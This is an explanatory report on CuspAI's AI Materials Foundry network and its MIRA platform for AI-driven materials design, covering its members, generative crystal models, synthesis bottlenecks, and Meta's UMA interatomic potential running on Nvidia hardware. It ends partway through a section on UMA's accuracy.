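# The AI Materials Foundry: CuspAI's network for designing new materials with Nvidia, Meta and over 45 partners

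## What the AI Materials Foundry is and who belongs to it

The AI Materials Foundry is an international network of companies, laboratories and data providers that aims to use artificial intelligence to design new materials. CuspAI, a British company based in Cambridge, launched it on 20 July 2026 with more than 45 founding members, including the chip designer Nvidia, Meta, Samsung and Hyundai Motor Group. Unlike a foundry in the electronics industry, which makes chips, the AI Materials Foundry is not a factory. Members keep their own buildings and staff, and CuspAI intends its software platform, MIRA, to coordinate the work between them.

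The launch came on the same day as news of a $450 million funding round, according to Reuters' *UK government, Bezos back CuspAI's $450 million round*. In its launch announcement, reproduced in full in North American Clean Energy's *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*, CuspAI justifies the network by arguing that engineers in semiconductors, clean energy and advanced manufacturing understand well enough what an innovation requires but lack the materials to build it. Chad Edwards, CuspAI's chief executive, predicted that without fast progress this one shortage would constrain the next 50 years of industry, but he gave no figures to support the forecast.

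Edwards and Max Welling founded CuspAI in 2024. Edwards is a chemist from South Wales who worked in Google's quantum computing group and at the chemicals company BASF. He then led the commercial side of Cambridge Quantum, which grew from 14 employees to more than 550 before a merger, according to Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government fund that has invested in CuspAI. Welling, the chief technology officer, is a professor of machine learning at the University of Amsterdam and a former vice president at Microsoft Research. He co-invented the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed description of its training examples and can then generate new examples. Aron Walsh, who designs materials by computer at Imperial College London, became chief scientific officer in January 2026 and continues his research at Imperial, as Kakar reported in *Imperial expert leads science at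 £2 billion AI materials company CuspAI*.

In August 2026 CuspAI listed eight advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, and Martin van den Brink, the former technology chief of the chip-equipment maker ASML. Another adviser, Abhi Talwalkar, chairs Lam Research and sits on the board of AMD. Both companies are founding members of the Foundry.

### How a new material gets from idea to product

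Chemists have found most of today's materials by trial and error. They start from a substance that nearly does the job, change an ingredient or a heating step, make a sample, measure it and repeat. Sovereign AI says this usually takes years or even decades. In a statement that CuspAI (2026) published, Susumu Kitagawa, a Kyoto University chemist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, said that decades of designing, making and testing materials had taught him how small a part of the possible materials anyone has explored. Even after a sample works in the laboratory, a manufacturer still has to make it by the kilogram and then by the tonne, at a price customers will pay, and show that it lasts.

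The basic terms can be explained using a solid that takes carbon dioxide out of the air. A *property* is a measurable trait of a material, such as the weight of carbon dioxide that one gram of the solid can hold. Properties depend on which atoms a solid contains and on its *crystal structure*, the repeating pattern in which those atoms sit. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but their different patterns make diamond hard and graphite soft enough to write with. A *candidate* is a proposed material that nobody has yet shown to work, such as a porous crystal that exists only as a computer file of atomic positions. *Simulation* means calculating how a candidate would behave, for example how tightly carbon dioxide would stick to the walls of its pores. *Synthesis* means making the material, perhaps by heating a metal salt and an organic compound in a solvent until crystals form. *Validation*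 means checking the prediction by experiment, for example by exposing the sample to carbon dioxide and weighing how much it takes up.

*Inverse design* reverses the traditional order of work by fixing the properties first and then looking for a structure that has them. For example, a solar-cell maker might specify which colours of light a layer must absorb and ask software to propose compounds that would absorb them. Cheng (2026), in *CuspAI*, an article from the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, says the company's platform works this way and judges candidates on both their performance and whether anyone can make them. Kleiner Perkins co-led the July funding round, so this description comes from an investor in the company.

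Screening instead starts with a list of candidates and discards the ones that fail. *From 65,578 Candidates to 15 Altermagnetic MOFs* (Osama, 2026) describes such a search among metal-organic frameworks, or MOFs, which are porous crystals of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. The researchers combined symmetry rules, a machine-learning model and density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method that computes the energy of a group of atoms accurately but slowly. They ended with 15 frameworks that should show an unusual form of magnetism. These results are computational, so a chemist would still have to make and measure each framework.

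Many AI-designed materials have stopped at that last step. Generative models propose new structures resembling those they learned from. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers evaluate most of these models only in simulation, so many predicted materials never reach a laboratory. A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, calls the gap between designing a material by computer and making it one of the biggest bottlenecks in the field. Both institutions belong to the Foundry and have an interest in closing that gap, but the complaint predates the network. Fortune (2025) noted that some earlier AI projects had produced recipes for substances that were too difficult to manufacture. Edwards told the magazine that CuspAI's own models take synthesis into account. He put the time needed to reach a new material that meets a customer's specification at six months, compared with the usual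 decade, and hoped to cut it to one or two months within two years.

### Four resources and 49 members

CuspAI says software-led discovery needs plenty of good training data, enough computing power to screen billions of candidates, laboratories that can make the chosen ones, and experts who can interpret the results. It presents the Foundry as the first network to bring all four together. TNW's *A British AI lab signed up Nvidia, Meta and Samsung* noted that some partners, including Nvidia, had joined similar coalitions before.

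CuspAI named its data partners separately, so data is the easiest resource to match with members. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), a non-profit, curates the Cambridge Structural Database of organic and metal-organic crystal structures (CCDC, *About Us*). The German institute FIZ Karlsruhe runs the counterpart for inorganic crystals, which its *ICSD data provide the basis for a new global AI initiative* (2026) calls one of CuspAI's key sources of experimental data. The publisher Wiley licenses scientific literature. Nvidia provides computing. Meta contributes a trained model of how atoms interact, which makes simulation faster. This fits the scheme less neatly because it is neither data nor hardware. Fifteen laboratories are listed, seven of them Dutch.

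CuspAI did not name the members that supply expertise. The obvious sources are the industrial companies, which know what a material has to survive in a chip plant or a waterworks. But these companies also come to the Foundry for help, and many look more like customers than suppliers. According to CuspAI, a partner first states what it needs, such as a semiconductor with particular electrical properties or a polymer below a set cost, and MIRA then looks for candidate materials. Members also learn to run MIRA in their own research departments. Mitsui Chemicals says in its statement on CuspAI's site that it sees the Foundry as a chance to strengthen its competitive advantage and plans to bring the technology in-house.

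CuspAI's announcement lists 31 founding partners, 15 laboratories and three data entries, for a total of 49. The announcement lists the founding partners alphabetically, while the table groups them by main business. The table also sorts each member by how much it or CuspAI disclosed about its role.

| Group | Contribution stated | General endorsement only | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding partners: computing and IT (4) | Meta, Nvidia | SoftBank Corp. | LG CNS |
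| Founding partners: chips, chipmaking equipment and displays (10) | – | Applied Materials, Kioxia, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Universal Display Corporation | AMD, ASMPT, Hitachi High-Tech, Samsung, VisionPower Semiconductor Manufacturing Company |
| Founding partners: chemicals and materials (12) | – | 3M, Fujifilm, Kemira, Mitsui Chemicals, Qnity Electronics, Resonac | Henkel, Johnson Matthey, JSR Corporation, Merck, Topsoe, Umicore |
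| Founding partners: solar cells (2) | Oxford PV | – | Caelux |
| Founding partners: vehicles and tyres (2) | – | Hyundai Motor Group | Goodyear |
| Founding partners: scientific instruments (1) | – | – | Shimadzu |
| Laboratories: institutes and research programmes (7) | A*STAR, Henry Royce Institute, imec | Tyndall National Institute | AMOLF, Big Chemistry, Dutch Institute for Fundamental Energy Research (DIFFER) |
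| Laboratories: universities (4) | Cambridge | – | Amsterdam, Eindhoven University of Technology, Technical University of Denmark |
| Laboratories: companies (4) | – | – | ATLANT 3D, Avantium, hte, VSParticle |
| Data partners (3) | CCDC, FIZ Karlsruhe with ICSD, Wiley | – | – |
| Total (49) | 10 | 14 | 25 |

Only ten members have a stated contribution. Seven of these contributions are specific: Nvidia's computing, Meta's model, the three bodies of data, and equipment at two laboratories. A*STAR has an autonomous laboratory where automated systems carry out experiments on metal-organic frameworks. At the University of Cambridge, a team under Shijing Sun is developing robotic platforms that make and test materials. The other three offers are broader. The Henry Royce Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for advanced materials, promised its expertise, facilities and networks. Imec,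 a semiconductor research centre in Belgium, offered experimental infrastructure and knowledge of computing, and Oxford PV offered its expertise in solar materials.

Fourteen members gave only a general endorsement. Kioxia, which makes memory chips, hoped the initiative would open new possibilities in memory materials, and Tokyo Electron, which builds chipmaking equipment, thought it "could disrupt the current business model in the industry", according to the partner quotations in imec's *CuspAI launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a global network to accelerate breakthrough discoveries*. Applied Materials and Lam Research mentioned their knowledge of chipmaking processes but did not commit to supplying anything specific. Kemira and Hyundai had worked with CuspAI before the launch, which gives their endorsements some weight, but neither specified what it would bring to the network.

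CuspAI's site carried 22 member statements in August 2026. Eight came from members with a stated contribution and 14 from the endorsers; Cambridge and the Henry Royce Institute published theirs separately. For the other 25 members, just over half, the launch material gives only a name. Samsung, AMD and Henkel are among them. So is Merck, though the list does not specify whether this is the German or the American company of that name. The lack of detail is weak evidence of inactivity, since industrial research agreements are often confidential, but it means an outsider cannot tell a company with a project under way from one that has only lent its name.

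The reported number of partners also varies slightly between sources. CuspAI says "over 45". A*STAR wrote that it was joining 47 other partners, which makes 48, one fewer than on the published list, and nobody has explained the difference. Reuters called the Foundry a coalition of more than 45 companies, which overstates the number of companies because the list includes four universities and several public research institutes.

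### Changes since the launch

The membership appears not to have changed since July. In a release on 19 November 2026, CuspAI still counted over 45 partners and named no new ones. It also announced that Kitagawa had joined its advisory board. He shared his Nobel Prize with Richard Robson and Omar Yaghi for developing metal-organic frameworks, and he will advise CuspAI on using AI to discover and design these and other new materials.

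CuspAI opened an office in Singapore around the time of the launch to support its work with the national research agency there and serve customers in the region. In November it listed the same locations as in the summer, with headquarters in Cambridge and operations in London, Amsterdam, Berlin, Tokyo, Singapore and the United States. The network is planned to have regional hubs in the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* (2026).

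The American hub is the least settled part of this plan. Konrad (2026) reported in *Scoop* in April 2026 that John Giannandrea, who had retired two weeks earlier after years leading AI at Apple, would work part-time with CuspAI and lead its effort to open an office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Konrad relied on three unnamed sources, and the role had no formal title. Giannandrea and CuspAI declined to comment. At the launch, CuspAI confirmed that he would help set up US foundry operations, and in August its website listed him as an adviser. In its November release, CuspAI named the seven other advisers from that list but omitted him, without saying whether his role had changed. Neither that release nor the July announcement gives a location or an opening date for the US operations.

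## How CuspAI's MIRA platform runs a materials project

CuspAI's platform, MIRA, contains models that propose structures, models that predict how those structures would behave, and a software agent that decides which model to run next and what to do with the result. According to CuspAI, MIRA also sends the best candidates to a laboratory and uses the measurements to improve its predictions. Most of this design is older than the Foundry. In the abstract of a talk at New York University, Welling (2025) described generative models, evaluation tools of differing accuracy, language models that search the scientific literature, and an agent to direct the search.

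### The design cycle

CuspAI gave its fullest account of the cycle in its launch announcement, which North American Clean Energy reproduced. The table divides that account into seven steps. The inputs and outputs follow CuspAI's description, with some added detail. The last column lists common failures in this kind of research, which CuspAI did not discuss.

| Step | Input | Output | How it can fail |
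|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | A member's technical need | Target properties and limits, such as a maximum cost | The target omits something the product needs |
| Generate | The targets and a generative model | Candidate structures | Candidates are unstable, or nearly identical to known materials |
| Predict | Candidate structures | Estimated properties of each one | The chemistry differs too much from the training data, so the estimates are wrong |
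| Select | The estimates and their uncertainty | A shortlist | Lucky errors lift poor candidates to the top |
| Plan the synthesis | A shortlisted structure and the equipment available | A recipe | The recipe yields a different crystal, or none |
| Route | The recipe | A job at a particular laboratory | The laboratory lacks a tool or has a long queue |
| Learn | Measurements | Updated models and a new set of choices | Results are too few or too noisy, or nobody records the failures |

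Prediction and selection alternate in practice. In an interview for Latent Space's *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, published in February 2026, Welling described running simulations in stages. Those that need little computation come first and remove the obviously useless candidates, and those that need more run only on what is left. In a project for the Finnish chemicals company Kemira, the partners cut more than 5,000 designs to about 20, according to CuspAI's *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential to Remove “Forever Chemicals”* (2026).

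CuspAI's website condenses the process into five stages and adds a final one, scaling a material up to a "production-ready result". The cycle in the launch announcement doesn't include this step, and neither text explains what MIRA does once a material works in the laboratory.

### How a generative model proposes a structure

Screening can only find materials that are already on a list of candidates. In *MatterGen* (2023), Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who built the crystal generator of that name, estimated that the largest searches had covered between one and ten million previously unknown crystals. They put the number of possible four-element compounds at about ten billion, counting only the proportions of the elements and not the many ways to arrange the atoms. A generative model can propose materials without such a list. It learns from a large database which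 structures are probable and then draws new ones from that distribution, as *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* (2025) explains. For a crystal, it has to produce the elements, the position of each atom, and the size and shape of the *unit cell*, the small block that repeats to fill the solid.

The variational autoencoder, which Welling co-invented, was an early way to do this. It dates from 2013, and Metni, Ruple and colleagues (2025), in *Generative models for crystalline materials*, trace the field from there through diffusion models to molecules and then crystals. The method uses two neural networks. An encoder turns a structure *x* into a short list of numbers *z*, or more exactly into a range of likely values for *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into a structure. Training maximises

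E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the original accurately. The second measures how much the distribution of the encoder's codes, *q*(*z* | *x*), differs from a simple bell-shaped one, *p*(*z*). Without this penalty, the codes could form scattered clumps, and a code from the gaps between them would decode to nonsense. The penalty lets a researcher draw a code at random and usually get a plausible structure, or move step by step through the codes towards structures with a better predicted property.

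However, a decoder that writes out every position at once can easily put two atoms slightly too close together, which can make an otherwise sensible structure impossible. *Diffusion models* build the structure gradually. During training, a program adds more and more random noise to known crystals, and a network learns to remove a little of it at a time. To generate a new crystal, the network starts from random atoms and repeats this correction until a structure emerges.

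Some models combine both methods. *Deep learning generative model for crystal structure prediction* (2024) presents one that was trained on more than 670,000 structures and lets the user set the composition and pressure. The researchers tested it on 3,547 experimentally known crystals that were not in its training data. It found the right structure within 800 attempts for 59.3% of them, and for 83.2% of those with fewer than 20 atoms in the unit cell. This is an easier task than MIRA's, because the researchers supplied the composition and a correct answer existed.

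To aim at a property, the network also needs to know the target. MatterGen does this in two stages. Its base model first learns from stable crystals in general. The researchers then add small adjustable components, called adapters, and continue the training on a smaller set of crystals whose property values are known. During generation, a technique called classifier-free guidance compares two corrections at every step:

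guided correction = *s*(*x*) + *w* [*s*(*x*, *c*) − *s*(*x*)].

Here *s*(*x*) is the correction the network would make with no target, *s*(*x*, *c*) is the correction for target *c*, and *w* sets how strongly to apply the difference between them. A large *w* usually brings the results closer to the target but makes them less varied. Guidance makes a match more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so someone still has to check every structure.

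Rotating a crystal changes the coordinates of its atoms but leaves the crystal itself the same. An ordinary network has to learn this from many rotated examples. An *equivariant* network has the rule built in, so for any rotation *R* of the atomic positions *x*, the predicted forces *f* satisfy *f*(*Rx*) = *R f*(*x*). If the atoms turn by 90 degrees, the predicted forces turn by 90 degrees too. Predicted quantities without a direction, such as energy, stay the same.

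Welling helped develop such networks with Taco Cohen, whom he called the main driver of the work. He told Latent Space that these networks need much less data, but that training an ordinary network on many rotated copies of the data sometimes works better, because the built-in constraints can make training harder. MatterGen's denoising network is equivariant.

### What MatterGen achieved

MatterGen is a useful comparison for MIRA because Microsoft published its method and test results in detail. Researchers in Microsoft's AI-for-science group developed it. Welling had helped lead Microsoft's research in that area, according to Sovereign AI, but he did not co-author the MatterGen paper. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025, and later papers such as *Conditional Generative Models Enable Targeted Exploration of MAX Phase Design Space*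 (2026) cite that version.

Zeni and colleagues trained the base model on 607,684 stable structures with up to 20 atoms in the unit cell. They generated 1,024 crystals and checked them with density functional theory (DFT). They measured stability by *energy above the hull*, which is how much energy per atom a crystal could release by breaking down into the most stable known combination of materials. They counted crystals below 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom as stable, and 75% passed. Only 3% fell below zero, which would make them more stable than any known alternative. The wider limit is reasonable because useful materials such as diamond are also slightly less stable than an alternative, but passing it means only that a crystal might be possible to make.

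The generated atomic positions were also accurate. In 95% of the structures, the atoms moved less than 0.076 ångström on average as they settled in a DFT calculation, about a seventh of the radius of a hydrogen atom. About 68% of the structures were not in the reference database of roughly a million crystals.

A MatterGen model trained on the same data as the previous best generator scored 1.8 times as high on a combined measure of stable, unique and new structures. Training on a larger dataset raised the score by a further factor of 1.6. This partly supports CuspAI's emphasis on data, although MatterGen's extra structures came from calculations and CuspAI stresses experimental records.

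MatterGen's advantage over older methods varied with the number of elements in a compound. For compounds of five elements, it found more structures on the hull from 10,240 samples than element substitution did from about 70,000 or random search from 600,000. For compounds of three or four elements, substitution was about as efficient or better. Steering worked only in part. When the researchers asked for a particular crystal symmetry, on average 20% of the stable, unique and new structures had it. In a test with a limited number of calculations, MatterGen found up to 47 stable, unique and new structures above a demanding magnetic target, compared with 26 structures in its labelled training data. All these checks were calculations, and the researchers noted that a practical magnet would need to meet further conditions.

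Most crystal diffusion models also cannot change the number of atoms during generation, according to *MiAD* (Okhotin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025). Someone has to choose that number at the start, and a poor choice rules out the right crystal however well the denoising works. *MiAD* proposes a way around this limit.

### Research by CuspAI's own scientists

The public systems most closely related to MIRA's generator come from Aron Walsh, CuspAI's chief scientific officer, and his group at Imperial College London. Before joining the company, he helped create Chemeleon, which generates crystals from written descriptions. *LapidaryEngine* (2026), which presents a conversational system built on Chemeleon's design, explains that design. One part, Crystal CLIP, trains a text model on pairs of descriptions and crystals, so that a description and a crystal get similar lists of numbers if they match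 and different ones if they don't. The numbers for a new description then guide a diffusion model as it removes noise from the elements, atomic positions and unit cell. A chemist could therefore request a structure in words, though describing a structure is very different from listing the requirements for a chip.

All these models tend to produce variations on their training data, a weakness that Walsh's later work addresses. In *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), he and Hyunsoo Park score a generator's output and adjust the generator so that high-scoring crystals become more likely. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026), which he co-wrote, examines how new the generated structures are. A crystal missing from every database may still be a familiar structure with one element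 swapped for another, which a chemist could have proposed without AI.

These papers show how CuspAI's scientific chief thinks about the problem, but they do not describe MIRA. The 2026 paper lists British research grants and an Imperial scholarship as its funding, and Walsh declares his CuspAI post as a competing interest. CuspAI has not named the generator inside MIRA or published test results for it.

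### What the agent adds

The generator, stability model and DFT program are separate tools, and a chemist at CuspAI originally decided which to run and in what order. Welling gave Latent Space the example of a porous material that turns out to collapse when shaken. The team then adds a stability test to its toolkit and workflow, and over time an agent becomes able to run such workflows. Welling said the agent could be a language model trained in chemistry or a *Bayesian optimiser*, a statistical method that chooses the next test based on the expected result and how uncertain it is.

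The agent also has to set up each tool properly. A DFT calculation has many settings, and a poor choice can produce a precise but meaningless number. Welling said non-specialists normally have to ask an expert for help with this, and he wants to automate that help first. In the Foundry, CuspAI says, MIRA also matches the synthesis route to members' equipment and picks a laboratory by capability, location and throughput (how many samples it can process in a given time). The company has not explained how MIRA weighs these criteria when, for example, the best-equipped laboratory is also the slowest.

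Welling was more cautious about automation than the launch announcement. He said CuspAI's agents were "in various stages of maturity" and that he did not expect a laboratory without people for a long time. A chemist would still judge the list of candidates. He also said that a new class of materials means retraining models and bringing experts back in, because the laboratory set-up and measuring machines also change. This could add substantial work for a network whose members make products as different as tyres and memory chips. Some knowledge carries over between projects, but a good result in water treatment would be weak evidence of how MIRA performs on semiconductors.

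### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can directly inspect only the simulation layer. In April 2026, CuspAI released the code of kUPS, its simulation toolkit, along with Tojax, which converts models from one machine-learning framework to another. *A GPU-Native Nested Sampling Framework for Finite-Temperature Materials Modelling*, a November 2026 paper on simulating materials at realistic temperatures, cites both. Anyone can run this software and compare its results with those of other programs.

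The rest of MIRA is known only from descriptions by CuspAI and its investors. The agent has no public benchmark, and no figures show how often its synthesis plans succeed. Independent evidence would matter most for synthesis. Kleiner Perkins, one of the investors, calls predicting whether a material can be made the hard part. *The Rise of Generative AI for Metal-Organic Framework Design and Synthesis* (Duan et al., 2025) still listed the feasibility of synthesis among the field's remaining problems.

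The evidence for a working feedback loop is also mixed. In December 2025 CuspAI wrote that it had completed the first full version of the system and was running it end to end with partners, using experimental results to inform later decisions. As proof it cited SkyVault, a project that took carbon-capture materials from design to laboratory tests in six months, but the post included no measurements. In the Latent Space interview, which appears to date from about the same time, Welling said experiments had so far come at the end of the process and the company was now connecting the platform to faster experiments. Both accounts can be true if results came back slowly and in small numbers, but the system would then have had little data to learn from.

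### Example: a semiconductor with a target bandgap

A *bandgap* is the energy an electron needs to jump from the highest filled energy levels in a solid to the empty levels above, where it can carry a current. Silicon has a bandgap of about 1.1 eV and absorbs visible light, which carries more energy than that. A crystal with a bandgap of 3.0 eV lets nearly all visible light through. Suppose a display maker wants such a crystal for transparent transistors. The project numbers below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

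The company asks for a bandgap between 2.8 and 3.2 eV, no lead or cadmium, and a film that forms below 400 °C. It should also state how easily electrons must move through the crystal, because otherwise MIRA may return transparent insulators that are useless as transistors.

The next step has a published precedent. Zeni and colleagues adapted MatterGen using 42,000 structures with calculated bandgaps and set a target of 3.0 eV. The bandgaps of the new structures shifted clearly towards that target. The stability setting also needs thought. In *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026), researchers used MatterGen to look for oxides of hafnium and zirconium and deliberately requested structures about 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The electrically switchable form they wanted typically lies 0.05 eV above the most stable form, so a search for only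 the most stable crystals could have missed it.

MIRA generates 100,000 candidates for the display maker. A fast model of atomic forces checks the stability of each in one second, or 28 hours in total on one processor. DFT would take five hours per candidate, or 500,000 processor-hours in total. The fast check leaves 5,000 candidates. It doesn't predict their bandgaps, which depend on the electrons, so a second model has to estimate them.

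Suppose 50 of the 5,000 candidates have a suitable bandgap. The second model accepts 45 of them, but it also wrongly accepts 5% of the other 4,950, or about 248. The model classifies about 95% of all the candidates correctly, yet only 15% of the 293 it accepts are suitable, because unsuitable candidates far outnumber suitable ones.

MIRA runs a more accurate calculation on the 293 candidates because standard DFT tends to underestimate bandgaps. A generator trained on standard DFT values can propose a crystal with a calculated bandgap of 3.0 eV that measures 4 eV in the laboratory. After this check, 20 candidates remain, and the budget covers six samples.

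CuspAI says it selects experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty, so the six highest-ranked candidates are not necessarily the best ones to test. Candidate A might have a predicted bandgap of 3.0 eV, give or take 0.1, and belong to a well-studied family of oxides. Candidate B might be at 3.1 eV, give or take 0.6, and resemble seven other candidates on the list. Measuring B would improve the estimates for all eight, while measuring A is more likely to give the customer a usable material. A sensible plan includes both kinds of experiment, but CuspAI has not disclosed how MIRA balances them.

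For the six chosen crystals, the simplest recipe is to grind metal oxides together and heat the powder to 900 °C. The 400 °C limit applies only to the final film, and powder is enough for a first measurement of the bandgap. One laboratory can make and measure powders within two weeks. Another can deposit thin films but has a six-week queue. MIRA assigns the powder work to the first laboratory and books the second only for crystals that pass the bandgap measurement.

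X-ray scattering shows that two of the six powders have the wrong crystal structure. The other four have the right structure, but only one has a bandgap within the range, at 2.9 eV. All six results are useful if the laboratory records them correctly. The two powders with the wrong structure provide information about the recipe, but not about the bandgaps of the intended crystals. If someone records their measured bandgaps under the intended structures, the model will learn the wrong bandgaps for those structures.

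The successful crystal goes to the second laboratory. If it does not form as a film below 400 °C, the agent must either try another recipe for the same crystal or return to the generator with a stricter request.

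## Nvidia's computing and Meta's model of atoms

MIRA's simulation stage takes a lot of computing because it calculates the energy of an arrangement of atoms thousands or even millions of times. Nvidia makes the chips that run these calculations and writes software for them. Meta has trained a model that replaces the slowest calculation with a fast estimate.

### Why quantum calculations are slow

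The energy of a solid depends mostly on its electrons. Quantum mechanics describes them with a single equation that contains the coordinates of every electron. A block of 32 silicon atoms has 448 electrons and therefore 1,344 coordinates, far too many for a computer to solve the equation directly. Density functional theory (DFT) instead uses the electron density, which is the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons the solid has, and in principle it determines the solid's lowest possible energy.

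A DFT program starts with a guess at the electron density. It uses this guess to calculate the attraction and repulsion acting on an electron at each point, finds the states that electrons could occupy, and fills those with the lowest energy to get a new density. It repeats the cycle until the density stops changing. One part of the energy, which reflects how electrons avoid each other, has no exact formula that a computer can use. Researchers approximate it with formulas called *functionals*, and different functionals give different energies for the same crystal.

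Doubling the number of atoms doubles both the number of electron states and the amount of data needed to describe each one. The program must also check every state against every other, so the work grows roughly as *n*³ for *n* atoms. Ten times as many atoms take about 1,000 times as long. This limits researchers to systems of a few hundred atoms, according to Nvidia's *Building Custom Atomistic Simulation Workflows for Chemistry and Materials Science*.

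A single energy calculation is rarely enough. To *relax* a candidate, a program calculates the force on each atom, moves the atoms slightly in the direction of the forces, and repeats this until the forces almost vanish. *Molecular dynamics* simulates how the atoms move over time, usually in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating one nanosecond then takes about a million steps, and the forces must be recalculated at each one.

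### How a potential replaces DFT

A machine-learned interatomic potential leaves the electrons out. It learns from completed DFT calculations to predict the energy *E* directly from the elements and positions of the atoms. The forces follow from the energy:

*F* = −∇*E*.

The symbol ∇*E* stands for how quickly the energy rises as each atom moves in each direction. The minus sign means that the force points towards lower energy. For two atoms joined by a springy bond, a simple potential would be

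*E*(*r*) = ½*k*(*r* − *r*₀)²,

where *r* is the distance between the atoms, *r*₀ is the distance at which they rest, and *k* is the stiffness of the bond. Suppose *k* is 30 eV per square ångström and *r*₀ is 2.0 ångströms. Stretching the bond to 2.1 ångströms raises the energy by 0.15 eV and produces a force of −3 eV per ångström, which pulls the atoms back together. A machine-learned potential has a neural network in place of this formula, but software finds the slope in the same way.

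Some networks predict forces separately from the energy, which is faster, but the two predictions may be inconsistent. The simulated atoms can then gain energy with no physical source, and over a million steps this can heat a crystal until it falls apart. Researchers call a potential *conservative* if its forces are calculated from its energy.

A potential also takes less computing because it considers each atom only with its near neighbours. An atom in a large crystal has about as many neighbours as one in a small crystal, so the work grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n*³. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) says such models cut a calculation from hours to less than a second. Meta said UMA, its Universal Model for Atoms, was 10,000 times faster, according to Semafor's *Meta releases new data set, AI model*. The two figures are consistent, since an hour divided by 10,000 is 0.36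 seconds.

Suppose MIRA has a batch of 1,000 candidate crystals with 32 atoms each, and each needs 100 steps to relax. At one hour of DFT per candidate, the low end of the range Wood and colleagues give, the batch takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks on one machine. In *A GPU-Native Nested Sampling Framework for Finite-Temperature Materials Modelling*, Unglert and colleagues at TU Wien in Vienna timed a potential called MACE-MP-0 on blocks of 32 silicon atoms, using an Nvidia H100 chip. The faster of two existing programs took 5.2 milliseconds per calculation. At that speed, the whole batch would take under nine minutes. A real relaxation would take somewhat longer, because these programs mostly calculated energies without forces.

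### What Meta trained UMA on

Most earlier potentials covered one kind of chemistry, such as inorganic crystals or small molecules. Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) wanted a single model for all kinds. FAIR combined five datasets containing nearly 500 million DFT calculations and more than 30 billion atoms. The datasets cover inorganic materials, molecules, catalyst surfaces, crystals made of molecules, and metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) for capturing carbon dioxide from air. Together they include almost every pair of non-radioactive elements.

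Version 1.2 raised the total to about 520 million calculations, according to Meta's *UMA changelog*. It added data on oxide catalysts, polymers, and the boundaries between electrolytes and inorganic solids. Meta reports that the small model improved by about 50% on biological molecules and 30% on electrolytes over version 1.1. The electrolyte data could help Foundry members working on batteries, and the polymer data could help its chemical companies.

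The datasets for inorganic materials use a DFT functional called PBE, while those for molecules use a more demanding one called ωB97M-V. A user therefore has to choose which dataset's settings UMA should reproduce. The right choice may not be obvious for an organic molecule on a metal oxide, and energies calculated under different settings are not directly comparable.

### How UMA works

UMA is an equivariant network, so the forces it predicts rotate with the crystal. It first gives each atom a list of numbers that represents its element. It then updates each atom's list using the lists of atoms within 6 ångströms. After several rounds of updates, the network converts the lists into an energy.

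A larger network can learn more from half a billion calculations, but it also takes longer at every step of a simulation. FAIR's solution is a *mixture of linear experts*. Where an ordinary network would multiply its input *x* by one table of numbers, UMA has several tables *W*ₖ, called experts, and adds their results in proportions *α*ₖ:

*y* = Σ *α*ₖ(*W*ₖ*x*).

The proportions depend on the elements present, the electric charge, the spin of the electrons and the chosen DFT settings. None of these normally changes while the atoms move. The software can therefore combine the experts once, before the simulation starts:

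*W*\* = Σ *α*ₖ*W*ₖ, so that *y* = *W*\**x*.

If two experts were the single numbers 2 and 4, mixed in proportions of 25% and 75%, the combined expert would be 3.5. Each of the next million steps would then need one multiplication by 3.5 instead of two multiplications and an addition. The small model has 32 experts, and FAIR found almost no benefit from increasing the number to 128.

FAIR also saved time in training. It first trained the network to predict forces directly, at low numerical precision. It then removed the part that predicted forces and continued at higher precision, calculating forces from the energy instead. Low precision alone would have worsened accuracy by as much as 20% to 50%, depending on the task and property.

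The paper describes models in three sizes. The speeds in the table are for 1,000 atoms on one H100 chip. The small model's figures come from version 1.2, which has faster software than the versions used for the other two rows.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active at each step | Steps per second | Atoms that fit on one chip | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 290 million | 6 million | 24 | Over 100,000 | Yes |
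| Medium | 1.4 billion | 50 million | 3 | Over 10,000 | Yes |
| Large | 700 million | 700 million | 1.6 | Over 1,000 | No |

At these speeds and with femtosecond steps, simulating 1,000 atoms for a nanosecond takes about 12 hours with the small model and almost four days with the medium one. Meta built the large model to show what extra size could achieve, and offers only the small and medium models for download.

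In FAIR's own comparison, a rival potential called Orb-v3 was faster than UMA with 1,000 atoms, running 30 steps per second. But UMA's small model was the only one in the comparison that could handle 50,000 atoms or more on one chip. With 100,000 atoms, it took ten seconds per step, so simulating a nanosecond would take nearly four months. Meta has since added software that spreads one simulation over many chips, and says it handles up to a million atoms.

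### How accurate UMA is

The medium model scored 0.929 out of 1 on Matbench Discovery, a public test of whether models can identify stable crystals. The score falls when a model misses stable crystals or accepts unstable ones. The result was slightly above the 0.925 scored by the previous best model in FAIR's comparison. FAIR had also trained UMA further on data that matched the test's DFT settings.

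The gain was larger for catalysts. In one benchmark, a model must find the position in which a molecule binds most strongly to a surface. UMA's medium model succeeded in 72% of cases, compared with 61% for the best earlier model.

Wood and colleagues also list the approximate error targets a model must meet to be useful in practice. The table compares some of these targets with UMA's average errors on structures outside its training data. All values are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

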